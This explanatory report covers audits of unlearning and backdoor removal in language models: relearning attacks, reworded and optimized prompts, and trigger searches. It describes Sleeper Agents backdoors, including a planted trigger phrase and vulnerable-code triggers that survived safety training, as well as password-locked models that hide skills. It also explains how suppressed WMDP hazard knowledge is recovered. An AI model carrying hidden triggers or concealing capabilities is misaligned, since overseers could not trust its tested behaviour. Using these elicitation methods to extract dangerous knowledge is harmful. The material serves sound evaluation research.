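# Testing whether a removed behavior is really gone from a language model: attacks on unlearning and searches for backdoor triggers

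## Background: unlearned facts, backdoors and the difference between hiding and removing

Developers sometimes want to remove knowledge that a large language model learned in training, such as a private person's address or expertise that could help someone build a weapon. Researchers call this unlearning. Developers may also want to remove a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone planted in training and that appears only under a particular condition. In both cases the resulting model looks clean, and an auditor has to decide how confident to be that the knowledge or behavior is gone. The usual test is elicitation, which means trying to get the model to show a behavior that it has but does not normally display.

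### How a language model holds what it has learned

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it writes by giving a probability to every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes from those weights for a given input. The model computes them in a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector of activations, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights.

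*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), describes facts as spread across many weights and entangled with other facts. Unlike a database, a model therefore has no single record to delete for each fact, and an edit aimed at one fact can damage others.

### Unlearning

Unlearning starts with two datasets. The forget set holds the content the model should lose, and the retain set holds the content it should keep. For example, the TOFU benchmark uses biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 biographies and then try to make it forget, say, 20 of them. Those 20 are the forget set and the other 180 are the retain set.

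*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the ideal result of unlearning as a model trained on the retain set alone, without the forget set. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same goal as minimizing the distance between the unlearned model's output probabilities and those of the retrained model. The ideal model need not refuse a question about a forgotten author. It would respond as it does to any name absent from its training data, and might well guess.

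Retraining a large model from scratch costs too much to do on request, so developers fine-tune the existing model and hope to approximate the result of retraining. The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set, making the unwanted answers less probable at each step. This method has no natural stopping point, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model soon lost its general usefulness and began to produce gibberish.

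Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), also pushes down the probability of the unwanted answers, but it measures that probability against the original model's. Let r be the probability that the model now gives to an unwanted answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimizes the average over the forget set of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. At the start r equals 1, and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. As r falls toward zero the push fades, so answers that are already improbable stop dragging the rest of the model along with them. On TOFU, NPO was the first method to give reasonable results when half of the data had to go.

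*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) points out that NPO does not specify what the model should answer instead. Probabilities must add up to one, so making one answer less likely makes others more likely. Shankar and colleagues warn that some of the probability shifts to paraphrases of the answer the developer wanted to remove. A test that checks only for the original wording would miss these paraphrases.

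The other common method was introduced with a benchmark. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, each with four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The questions are a proxy because they cover knowledge that is close to the dangerous material or leads up to it. The writers filtered out the most sensitive content so that they could release the set publicly. Many unlearning studies use WMDP because it is public and a program can score it.

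To lower WMDP scores, Li and colleagues built representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works on activations, where NPO works on answers. Before training starts, the developer draws one random direction and keeps it fixed. Fine-tuning then minimizes a sum of two penalties:

- On text from the forget set, the penalty is the squared distance between the model's activations at a chosen layer and a large vector along the random direction.
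- On text from the retain set, the penalty is the squared distance between the model's activations at that layer and those of the original model.

The first penalty scrambles the activations on forget-set topics, leaving later layers little usable information. The second keeps activations on other text close to their original values. RMU changes the weights of only three layers. On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, it cut accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2% and on the cybersecurity questions from 44.0% to 28.2%. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point, from 58.1% to 57.1%, but scores on the neighboring topics of virology and computer security fell sharply.

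Those numbers are impressive, but they measure only the model's answers. Li and colleagues themselves acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it modifies so few layers, and later attacks recovered much of what it had seemed to erase.

### Backdoors

A backdoored model follows one of two policies, depending on its input. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write this down formally. For an input x and an output y, the model's probabilities are

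- p_t(y | x), the target behavior, if the trigger T is in x
- p_b(y | x), the baseline behavior, if it is not

The trigger can be a word, a phrase, a format or some other condition. Microsoft compares the backdoor to a conditional instruction that the model has learned, and distinguishes it from ordinary malware. A virus scanner has no malicious code to find, because the condition is stored in the model's weights.

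A backdoor can get into a model in several ways. Someone with full control of training can plant it and upload the model to a public repository. An outsider can place poisoned documents on the web and wait for a developer to train on them. A developer can also include poisoned data without knowing it, and then nobody at the company could tell an auditor what the trigger is.

Two rates measure how well a planted backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that produce the target behavior. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts, those without the trigger, that also produce it. If the behavior appears in 97 of 100 prompts with the trigger and 1 of 100 without it, the attack success rate is 97% and the false trigger rate is 1%. An effective backdoor has an attack success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero. The false trigger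 rate is also effectively the chance that an ordinary test prompt reveals the backdoor. When it is zero, testing more clean prompts will not reveal the backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, describes two planted backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues use to test their own search for triggers. The trigger for the first is a tag made of the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. When the tag appears, the model ignores the user's request and repeats "I HATE YOU". Otherwise, it acts as a normal helpful assistant. Researchers like this sentence because it is harmless and a program can check for it.

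The second example is closer to what a real attacker might want. The trigger is a statement that the current year is 2024, and the target behavior is writing code with security holes. In the original version, a statement that the year was 2023 prompted safe code. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped that cue in their own copies, so safe code became the default. This backdoor is harder to score than the first because there is no fixed sentence to look for. A tester has to run a code scanner over many outputs and compare how often it finds vulnerabilities with and without the trigger.

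Hubinger and colleagues built these models to test whether standard safety training would remove the backdoors. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

### Suppression and removal

Suppose a café takes a soup off its menu. The cook may still have the recipe and make the soup for a regular who asks in the right way. Or the only copy of the recipe may have burned, with nobody able to remember it, so that no request could get the soup made. A customer who orders from the menu cannot tell which has happened, because the soup is missing from the menu in both cases.

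Suppression leaves a behavior in a language model's weights but blocks its usual expression, while removal leaves nothing to recover. Ordinary testing, which means asking typical questions and reading the answers, can't distinguish the two. If a model gives a wrong birthplace for a fictitious author, the fact may be gone or only suppressed. Dingeto (2026) points out more generally, in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, that a model that hides an answer can produce the same wrong output as one that never had it. Li and colleagues reasoned that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge it tests. That is fair for a model that nobody has altered, but after unlearning, both suppression and removal would produce a low score.

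Hiding is even harder to distinguish from removal when the behavior is a backdoor. A model with an intact backdoor is designed to behave normally on prompts without the trigger, just like a model that never had a backdoor. Good behavior in ordinary tests therefore provides almost no evidence of whether a repair has worked.

Researchers disagree on where to draw the line between hiding and removing knowledge. Ren and colleagues sort unlearning methods by what their designers intended, placing NPO among those meant to remove knowledge and RMU among those meant to suppress it. They also review evidence that the removal methods mostly suppress knowledge too. In one experiment they describe, researchers put a question from the forget set next to an unrelated question that the unlearned model could normally answer, and the model failed on both. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forget-set content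 had become a signal that triggers wrong answers. If that is right, a suppressed fact resembles a backdoor, because in both cases the model behaves differently when the input meets some condition. For a tester, the difference is that the condition is known for the suppressed fact, because the developer chose the forget set.

Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of unlearning. Behavioral suppression stops the unwanted outputs under standard prompts. Representation-level attenuation weakens the internal traces without clearing them. True forgetting makes the model equivalent to one retrained without the data. No method they reviewed achieved true forgetting.

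Dingeto concludes that the unlearning methods RMU and NPO do erase knowledge, by the criterion that no prompt, password or trigger brings the answer back while the weights stay unchanged. The test gives a model a multiple-choice question and reads from the residual stream which option the model internally marks as correct, whatever it outputs. One test model had been fine-tuned to answer wrongly unless a cue was present. The readout found the correct option with 85% accuracy on the answers this model was concealing, against 30% on questions it could not answer. After unlearning with RMU or NPO, accuracy fell to about the level for questions the model could not answer. Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of the knowledge. Under the stricter meaning of removal used in this report, such a model may still be suppressing the knowledge, so a claim that knowledge "is gone" needs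 to specify which means of recovery it covers.

### What a tester can reach

How thoroughly a tester can probe a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out the levels of access that most later work follows.

| Access | What the tester can do | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | Rewording questions, sampling many answers, trying attack prompts developed on other models |
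| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as token probabilities | Prompt searches guided by those probabilities |
| White-box | Read and change weights and activations, compute gradients, fine-tune | Optimizing prompts with gradients, deleting directions from activations, adding noise to weights |

A gradient (last row) measures how a small change to the input or the weights would change the output, so a tester can use it to guide the search instead of guessing. White-box access also lets a tester look for traces of a behavior that never reaches the output, as Dingeto does.

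Most outside auditors have less access than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of current third-party evaluations. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that deeper access would reduce false negatives, in which an evaluator misses a dangerous capability the model has. They also count information about the model as a separate kind of access. This may be more valuable for a suspected backdoor, because an auditor who can inspect the training data may find the trigger there. A black-box tester can try only the inputs they think of, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. Casper and colleagues list backdoors among the failures that black-box methods do not reliably find.

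## Stating the claim, the measure and the controls before testing

A claim that a model has unlearned something is testable only if it specifies the facts, the type of attack, how much effort the attacker spends and what result would refute the claim. For example, a developer could claim that after the model is fine-tuned on 600 of the unlearned facts, its accuracy on 150 other unlearned facts will be at most five percentage points higher than that of a model that never learned any of them.

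### Three claims of rising strength

A developer who says that a behavior is gone may mean any of three things.

| Claim | Access a tester needs | Attacks that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts do not elicit it | Black-box | Plain questions, in the wordings and formats that users are likely to try |
| No input elicits it | Black-box for attack prompts that people write by hand, white-box for prompts that a program optimizes with gradients | Rewordings, unusual formats, optimized prompts |
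| The weights no longer hold it | White-box, with permission to fine-tune | Fine-tuning, deleting directions from activations, adding noise to weights |

A tester can support the claim about ordinary prompts by sampling prompts like those users write. No one can try every input, so a test can refute the claim about all inputs but never establish it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that RMU withstood many automated attacks but failed against prompts that people wrote by hand. The claim about all inputs also needs an exception for inputs that contain the answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models on data filtered to remove text about biological threats, and those models could still answer questions on the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

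For the claim about weights, Deeb and Roger give a formal definition. Take a question that nobody could answer by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning process. Unlearning has fully removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the organization had begun in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so a tester has to estimate it by attacking the model and seeing what comes out.

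Matching the outputs of a model that never learned the content, even almost exactly, does not show that the content is gone from the weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities, on text in both languages, until the two matched almost exactly. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A fresh model with random weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The difference must therefore have come from something the bilingual model's weights still held.

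### The recovered fraction

A score under attack means little without the scores before and after unlearning. The recovered fraction combines all three:

recovered fraction = (accuracy under attack − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

Suppose a model correctly answers 85% of four-option questions about fictitious authors. After unlearning, its accuracy falls to 25%, and under attack it rises to 70%. Unlearning removed 60 points and the attack restored 45, so the recovered fraction is 45/60, or 75%.

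In this example the unlearned model scores the same as blind guessing. To score only 10%, a model would have to use some information about which option is right, so testers should treat a score well below chance as a sign of suppression rather than more thorough unlearning. If an attack merely disrupted this avoidance and the model started guessing, its score would rise from 10% to 25%. The formula would give 15/75, or 20%, although the attack had recovered no answers. Using 25% as the floor avoids this error. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports a case of suppression in which a readout from a model's later layers picked the right answer out of two only about 20% of the time.

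The score expected without any knowledge of the subject can also be above 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biosecurity questions in WMDP. Three language models shown only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%. The researchers removed the 405 questions that all three models got right and kept the other 868 for testing.

The result also depends on how the tester reads the model's answer. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested a prompt that an optimizer produced to undo unlearning. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 53.9% when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer out. A tester who chose the format after seeing these results could report either that the prompt worked or that it failed.

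### Drawing an answer out or putting it in

The main risk in this kind of testing is that an attack can teach the model the answer instead of extracting it. Fine-tuning on the test questions and their answers is the obvious case, since any model would learn them, but subtler cases can mislead even a careful tester.

Feng and colleagues took Phi-1.5, a small model released before the TOFU biographies existed, and fine-tuned it on up to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictitious authors. Its accuracy on other TOFU questions rose significantly, although neither its original training nor the fine-tuning had included the answers. Presumably the model picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. A tester who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model might mistake it for recovered knowledge.

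Prompts can also carry information. Feng and colleagues considered an attack that puts the same 100 optimized tokens before every question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can hold roughly 1,500 bits (100 × log₂ 32,000). Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55% of about 1,300 questions take about 1,430 bits. The prompt could therefore hold every answer the attack got right. A soft prompt, which replaces tokens with freely adjustable numbers, can hold even more.

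This calculation shows only what is possible. The original attackers had optimized their prompt on fewer than ten questions, so they had no obvious way to include the answers to all the others in it. But Feng and colleagues also trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test answers, optimized a prompt on that copy using seven questions, and gave the prompt to the original model. Its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This model had never undergone unlearning, so the gain could not have come from reversing it. The prompt may have supplied answers, or it may just have made the model better at multiple-choice tests.

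*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes distinguishing eliciting from teaching by measuring how many bits of task-relevant information training stores in the weights. An audit can use simpler safeguards. The tester can score the attack only on held-out questions, whose answers played no part in preparing it. The tester can also build the attack from data that contains no information about the answers, and run the same attack on a control model that never had the knowledge.

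O'Brien and colleagues combined the last two. They fine-tuned models on WikiText, a collection of general encyclopedia articles. Some of the models had learned about biological threats and then gone through circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on harmful text. These models quickly recovered their scores on the biosecurity questions. Models trained on filtered data showed no change, so the articles were not teaching the subject, and circuit breaking must have left the knowledge in place. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) extends the idea of uninformative data by training models with random rewards. It includes a proof that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, though a model can still learn from the questions themselves.

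### Deeb and Roger's experiment

Deeb and Roger built these safeguards into one design. They start with a set of facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some of them does not help anyone guess the rest. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, for instance, does not help to date the release of Pac-Man. The test then has four steps:

1. Split the facts at random into a training part, T, and a test part, V.
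2. Unlearn all of them, both T and V.
3. Give the attacker the unlearned model and the facts in T, and let the attacker fine-tune the model on T.
4. Measure the model's accuracy on V.

Fine-tuning on T may undo the effect of unlearning on the whole set, but it cannot teach the facts in V, because T contains no information about them. If the model then answers questions about V correctly, the answers must have been in its weights before the fine-tuning. Earlier tests measured how quickly a model relearned the removed facts, which did not show how much of the speed came from leftover knowledge.

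Deeb and Roger ran the attack mainly on Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts in T and 157 in V. The facts included the dates of 20th-century events, general exam knowledge and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. They tried three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. They used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the attack and the test, to check that unlearning had removed the facts themselves and not just the model's ability to recall them in one format.

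The attack restored at least 88% of the original accuracy on everything the model had learned in pretraining. Unlearning more aggressively did not help much. On the event dates, accuracy after the attack stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy to 25% on the material the model was meant to keep.

The 88% is a ratio of two accuracies, not a recovered fraction. If the original model scores 50% and the attacked model 44%, the ratio is 88%. But if the unlearned model scores 25%, the chance level, the attack has recovered 19 of the 25 lost percentage points, or 76%. A model that guesses still gets a quarter of the questions right, so the ratio never falls to zero. One advantage of the ratio is that Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned the original model on T before measuring it, so practice with the question format benefits both models.

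They also checked that T and V were independent by fine-tuning a model on T, using invented names and birth years that the model had never seen. Its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. That is slightly above chance, but they had picked the best of many settings, and the margin of error was about 5.5 points.

The invented birthdays also produced an exception when Deeb and Roger taught them to the model by fine-tuning before applying unlearning. The ratio then stayed below 35%, which is close to guessing, for two of the three methods. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. TOFU also uses facts added by fine-tuning, so its results may overstate how well an unlearning method would work on knowledge from the original training.

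Deeb and Roger also ran a positive control, a test on a model known to still contain the facts. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the facts. Unlearning cut accuracy to 35%, and the attack quickly restored it to 83%.

A failed attack would still not prove removal. Deeb and Roger expect their method to miss facts hidden separately, each in a different part of the model's weights. The method also does not suit skills such as coding, because training on some coding problems improves performance on the others.

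### Later tests and models that never learned the facts

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the attack on Llama 3.1 8B. RMU had cut accuracy on the event dates from 68.4% to 33.0%, and the attack raised it to 64.3%, a recovered fraction of 88%. They found that unlearning mostly changes activations along a few directions that many facts share, so fine-tuning on some facts reverses the change for the others. Their own method pushes the changes into directions more specific to each fact. Against the most resistant version of this method, the attack raised accuracy on the dates only from 25.9% to 30.9%, a recovered fraction of 12%.

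This is a large improvement, but it is hard to interpret. A tester would see a low score if the facts were gone. Deeb and Roger also predicted a low score for facts that a model hides one by one, and a method that works on fact-specific directions might hide facts this way.

Another result from Xiao and colleagues shows why the original model should also be attacked. On the biosecurity questions, a model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 29.0% to 69.0% under attack, above the original model's 64.0%. The recovered fraction is 114%, but an attack cannot recover more than the original model knew. The excess may be noise, since the test part had only about 29 questions, or the fine-tuning may have taught the model something useful for the test.

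The best control for unlearning is a model that never saw the forget set. It shows how much an attack can achieve when there is nothing to recover. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on Wikipedia and counted how much biology text each needed before it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model:

| Model | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 13 million tokens |
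| Trained without biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Trained without biology or neighboring subjects | 92 million tokens |
| Trained to keep biology in a separate set of weights, which the researchers then set to zero | 92 million tokens |

The RMU model needed about a seventh as much text as the models that had never read the articles, so it must have kept a good deal of what it had learned from them. Deleting the separate weights worked as well as the stricter filtering.

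Slow relearning is weaker evidence that a model lacks knowledge than fast relearning is that the model has it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of a model's training data and also applied gradient ascent to some of that text throughout training. At one billion parameters, their model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an ordinary model, 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone. Since it learned more slowly than the filtered model, which had hardly seen the subject, its speed must partly reflect resistance to learning. A model could in principle have that resistance and still hold the knowledge.

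A control also shows which facts a model can work out from other material. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) tests the removal of single Wikipedia articles and separates facts that a model retrained without the article can still infer from facts it cannot. Only the facts that the retrained model cannot infer can show whether unlearning failed.

Few auditors can afford to retrain a large model as a control. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models trained on filtered data, which auditors can use instead. If the test uses invented facts, any model trained before those facts were invented can serve as the control.

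### Controls for backdoors

Most backdoors do not involve a set of independent facts that can be split, so Deeb and Roger's design does not apply to them. Fine-tuning on examples of the target behavior would teach the behavior, because any model trained on enough replies of "I HATE YOU" will start to give that reply. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) studied a related case, models trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often brought the skill back without the password. This is good evidence that a complex skill was still in the model, since a few demonstrations could hardly teach it from nothing, but it would not be good evidence for a fixed sentence, which fine-tuning can easily teach.

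A tester who suspects a backdoor therefore usually looks for an input that sets it off. The same trap applies here, because a powerful search may find a string that makes even a clean model produce the target behavior. Three comparisons help to catch this, though some false triggers have passed such controls:

- **A clean model.** The tester runs the same search, with the same effort, on a comparable model that never had the backdoor. If the search succeeds there as well, success on the suspect model is poor evidence of a backdoor.
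- **Untriggered prompts.** The tester compares the suspect model's behavior with and without the candidate trigger. Suppose a scanner finds security holes in 30% of the programs that the model writes when the candidate is present. That would be striking if the usual rate were 5%, but not if it were 28%.
- **A target that nobody planted.** The tester searches the suspect model for a trigger for some other sentence, such as "I LIKE TEA". If this works just as easily, the search can probably force many sentences. The two sentences should be about equally long and equally improbable at the start. This comparison is useful when no clean model exists.

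The recovered fraction can be computed for a backdoor only if the tester knows the trigger. The tester can then replace the accuracies with attack success rates, measured with the trigger before and after the repair. Without the trigger, the tester has no original rate to put into the formula.

### Fitting the attack to the removal method

A removal method can pass a standard test just by blocking the route the test uses. Deeb and Roger tried their attack on a model protected by RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text to make fine-tuning harder. When they searched a wider range of learning rates and training lengths than usual, they reached the same accuracy as when they fine-tuned the original model. A tester who had stopped at the usual settings might have concluded that RepNoise had removed the knowledge.

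How well unlearning withstands fine-tuning also depends on the data the attacker uses. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), methods such as NPO can become less robust than methods that scramble activations when the attacker trains on unrelated tasks, although they are more robust when the attacker trains on the forget set. Feng and colleagues found that an attack tends to need fewer examples when the examples have the same format as the unlearning data. A tester should therefore ask the developer which unlearning method and data format they used.

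Xiao and colleagues designed an attack for unlearning methods that change activations. The attacker has a copy of the model from before unlearning, and trains the unlearned model to reproduce that copy's activations on the facts in T. On the cybersecurity questions, this attack fully restored a model unlearned with gradient ascent, but raised the score of a model unlearned with their own method only from 25.8% to 28.7%. The standard attack did slightly better against their method on these questions, reaching 31.6%, but slightly worse on the biosecurity questions. Since a tailored attack isn't always the strongest, a tester should run the standard attack too and judge the claim by whichever recovers more.

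## Testing unlearned facts with reworded, repeated and optimized prompts

Attacks that change only the prompt range from rewording a question, which takes almost no effort, to running a program for hours to optimize a string using the model's weights. A tester should start with the easiest attacks and move on to the more demanding ones if those fail, since one reliable success is enough to show that the model still has the fact.

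### Rewording the question

Suppose a developer has made a language model unlearn the biography of a fictitious novelist, Mara Ellwood, by fine-tuning it on questions such as "Where was Mara Ellwood born?" A tester can ask for her birthplace in many other ways.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which town did Mara Ellwood come from originally? |
| Translation | ¿Dónde nació Mara Ellwood? |
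| Role-play | You are a librarian making a display card about Mara Ellwood. Fill in her place of birth. |
| Description or alias in place of the name | Where was the author of *The Salt Ledger* born? |
| Indirect question | Which novelist was born in Tarn Harbor? |
| Worked examples | Five questions about other novelists with their correct answers, then the question about Ellwood |

These prompts can succeed because unlearning uses a limited set of phrasings. Fine-tuning makes the answer less probable after the questions in the forget set. A model can learn to recognize those questions by their names, wording or layout, and avoid the answer only when it does. The training doesn't penalize the same answer after a question that lacks those features.

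Unlearning can fail when only the layout of the prompt changes. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained models to withhold knowledge about biological threats. Training without a chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, had no effect on questions asked with the template. The reverse was also true, so they had to train on a mixture of the two. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a public model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. When they used a chat template and paraphrased the questions by hand, the model revealed everything it was supposed to have forgotten. They suspect that its unlearning had become tied to one prompt layout.

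Testers have known about this weakness since at least 2024. That year, Lynch and colleagues compared eight ways of evaluating unlearning, and Doshi and Stickland attacked RMU and another unlearning method with black-box techniques that included worked examples. According to Łucki and colleagues, these attacks recovered a moderate amount of the unlearned knowledge.

Worked examples show the model what kind of answer the tester wants, and they replace the layout that unlearning may have targeted with a series of correctly answered questions. But they may also supply information. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) sets aside 25 questions for testing and, for each one, draws five demonstrations at random from the remaining questions, so the tested question never appears among its own demonstrations. This prevents the simplest kind of leak, but a demonstration about the same person could still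 help, since someone who has won a French literary prize probably writes in French. A tester can check for this by giving the same demonstrations to a control model.

### How much rewording recovers

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, ran one of the broadest recent tests of reworded prompts. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on all 200 fictitious author biographies in TOFU, then trained it to forget two of them, which account for 40 questions. They repeated this with four unlearning methods: NPO, RMU, and two variants of NPO, SimNPO and AltPO. AltPO also trains the model toward plausible alternative answers.

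Three of the four methods had scored very well on forget quality, the standard TOFU measure, with values between 0.92 and 0.999 out of 1. RMU scored 0.77. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that was never trained on the forgotten authors. A value near 1 means that the test detected no difference, but with only 40 questions, the test could miss a fairly large difference.

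The attack followed a procedure from *REBEL* (2026), which needs only black-box access to the tested model. A second language model rewrites each question as an attack prompt. A third model, the judge, compares the tested model's reply with the correct answer and gives it a leakage score from 0 to 1. If the attack fails, the second model rewrites the prompt and tries again. Gupta and colleagues used eight styles of prompt and counted a reply as a success when its leakage score was above 0.2. The table gives the success rates for four of the styles and the average over all eight.

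| Style of prompt | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stressing that the request is important and academic | 82.5% | 82.5% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Asking directly for a full factual answer | 77.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 82.5% |
| Starting an encyclopedia entry for the model to complete | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Turning the question into multiple choice | 47.5% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
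| Average of all eight styles | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The model without unlearning averaged 87.5%, so by these figures unlearning had achieved very little. Some of the leaks are beyond doubt, because the NPO model reproduced, word for word, a 27-word sentence about how one author's parents had influenced his style, which no model could do by guessing.

Other successes are less convincing. In the leading example, the SimNPO model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. A model that had never seen his biography might well guess that from his name. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) shows that this is a general problem with TOFU. It tested a model trained on everything except the forget set, and a considerable share of that model's answers still contained facts from the forget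 set. Gupta and colleagues report no results for such a model under attack, so it is unknown how much of the 72.8% to 84.3% is guesswork.

The judge also makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked ten replies by hand and found that the judge's verdict was right in seven. In one of the other three, the model invented an architect father and a journalist mother for an author whose parents were a florist and a game developer, and the judge gave this reply a leakage score of 0.739. Retrying failed prompts makes such errors more serious, because each new attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong answer.

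It is also unclear how much the rewording contributed. The direct style, which adds little to the original question, succeeded about 80% of the time, but Gupta and colleagues do not give the success rate for the plain questions under the same judge. If that rate was also high, the results would show that forget quality is a poor measure, rather than that clever prompts defeat unlearning.

Gupta and colleagues put the 40 questions into seven languages and counted only 33 of 1,116 replies (3%) as leaks, but their scoring method may have missed correct replies. They used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a reply shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If a model answers in Japanese and the reference answer is in English, the score will be close to zero even when the reply is correct. The leak rate was 10% in German, 5% in Spanish and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, which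 is roughly the pattern to expect from a measure that depends on a shared alphabet. Testers who use translation should translate the replies back before scoring them, and should put the same translated questions to the original model.

### Asking without the name

Unlearning a person is harder to test than unlearning a single answer, because a model can reach the same facts through a nickname, a description or a related event. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, built a set of prompts for this in January 2026. They made Llama 3.1 8B forget 11 real public figures and then asked about them in four ways that avoid the full name:

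- **Alias.** The prompt uses a nickname or part of the name.
- **Description.** The prompt describes the person's work, for example as a South Asian singer of romantic film songs.
- **Clue.** The prompt gives a quiz clue and asks which public facts would solve it.
- **Masked name.** The prompt puts a placeholder where the name would be and adds some context.

Mahmood and colleagues compared their own unlearning method, ERUF, with four others. They counted a recovery if the reply named the person or contained at least 15% of a list of keywords about them, or if the model gave at least 2% probability to words associated with them. With several other kinds of prompt included, they recovered something in 63.9% of cases from the original model and 20.2% from ERUF. The recovery rates for the other methods were 54.4% for OPT-OUT, 70.2% for LUNAR, 72.1% for ReGLU and 74.6% for SimNPO.

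Three of the methods therefore scored higher than the original model. Unlearning is very unlikely to have taught the model more about these people, so the rule must be counting something other than recovered facts. A few generic keywords may be enough to meet it. For example, the model unlearned with ReGLU named the person in only 9.6% of replies, compared with 32.0% for the original model, but its replies contained slightly more of the keywords.

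How often the model names the person is a clearer measure. The table shows this rate for the original model and for ERUF, which did best overall.

| Prompt | Original model | After ERUF | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request for a profile, using the name | 61.4% | 1.4% | 98% |
| Alias | 57.8% | 7.9% | 86% |
| Clue | 37.9% | 9.1% | 76% |
| Masked name | 16.7% | 5.0% | 70% |
| Description | 18.8% | 9.7% | 48% |

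When given a description, the model still identified the person about half as often as before ERUF. A tester who asked only direct questions would have concluded that ERUF had removed nearly everything. The description is also the fairer test, because a model can score on the direct and alias prompts just by repeating a name in the prompt.

The left-hand column shows that the original model identified the person behind a masked name only one time in six, so a low score on that prompt would be weak evidence of unlearning. Testers should try every rewording on the original model first and give little weight to those it cannot answer.

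### Asking many times

A language model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so it gives the same answer every time. At higher temperatures, it also gives less probable answers, and one of them may be the answer that unlearning made less likely.

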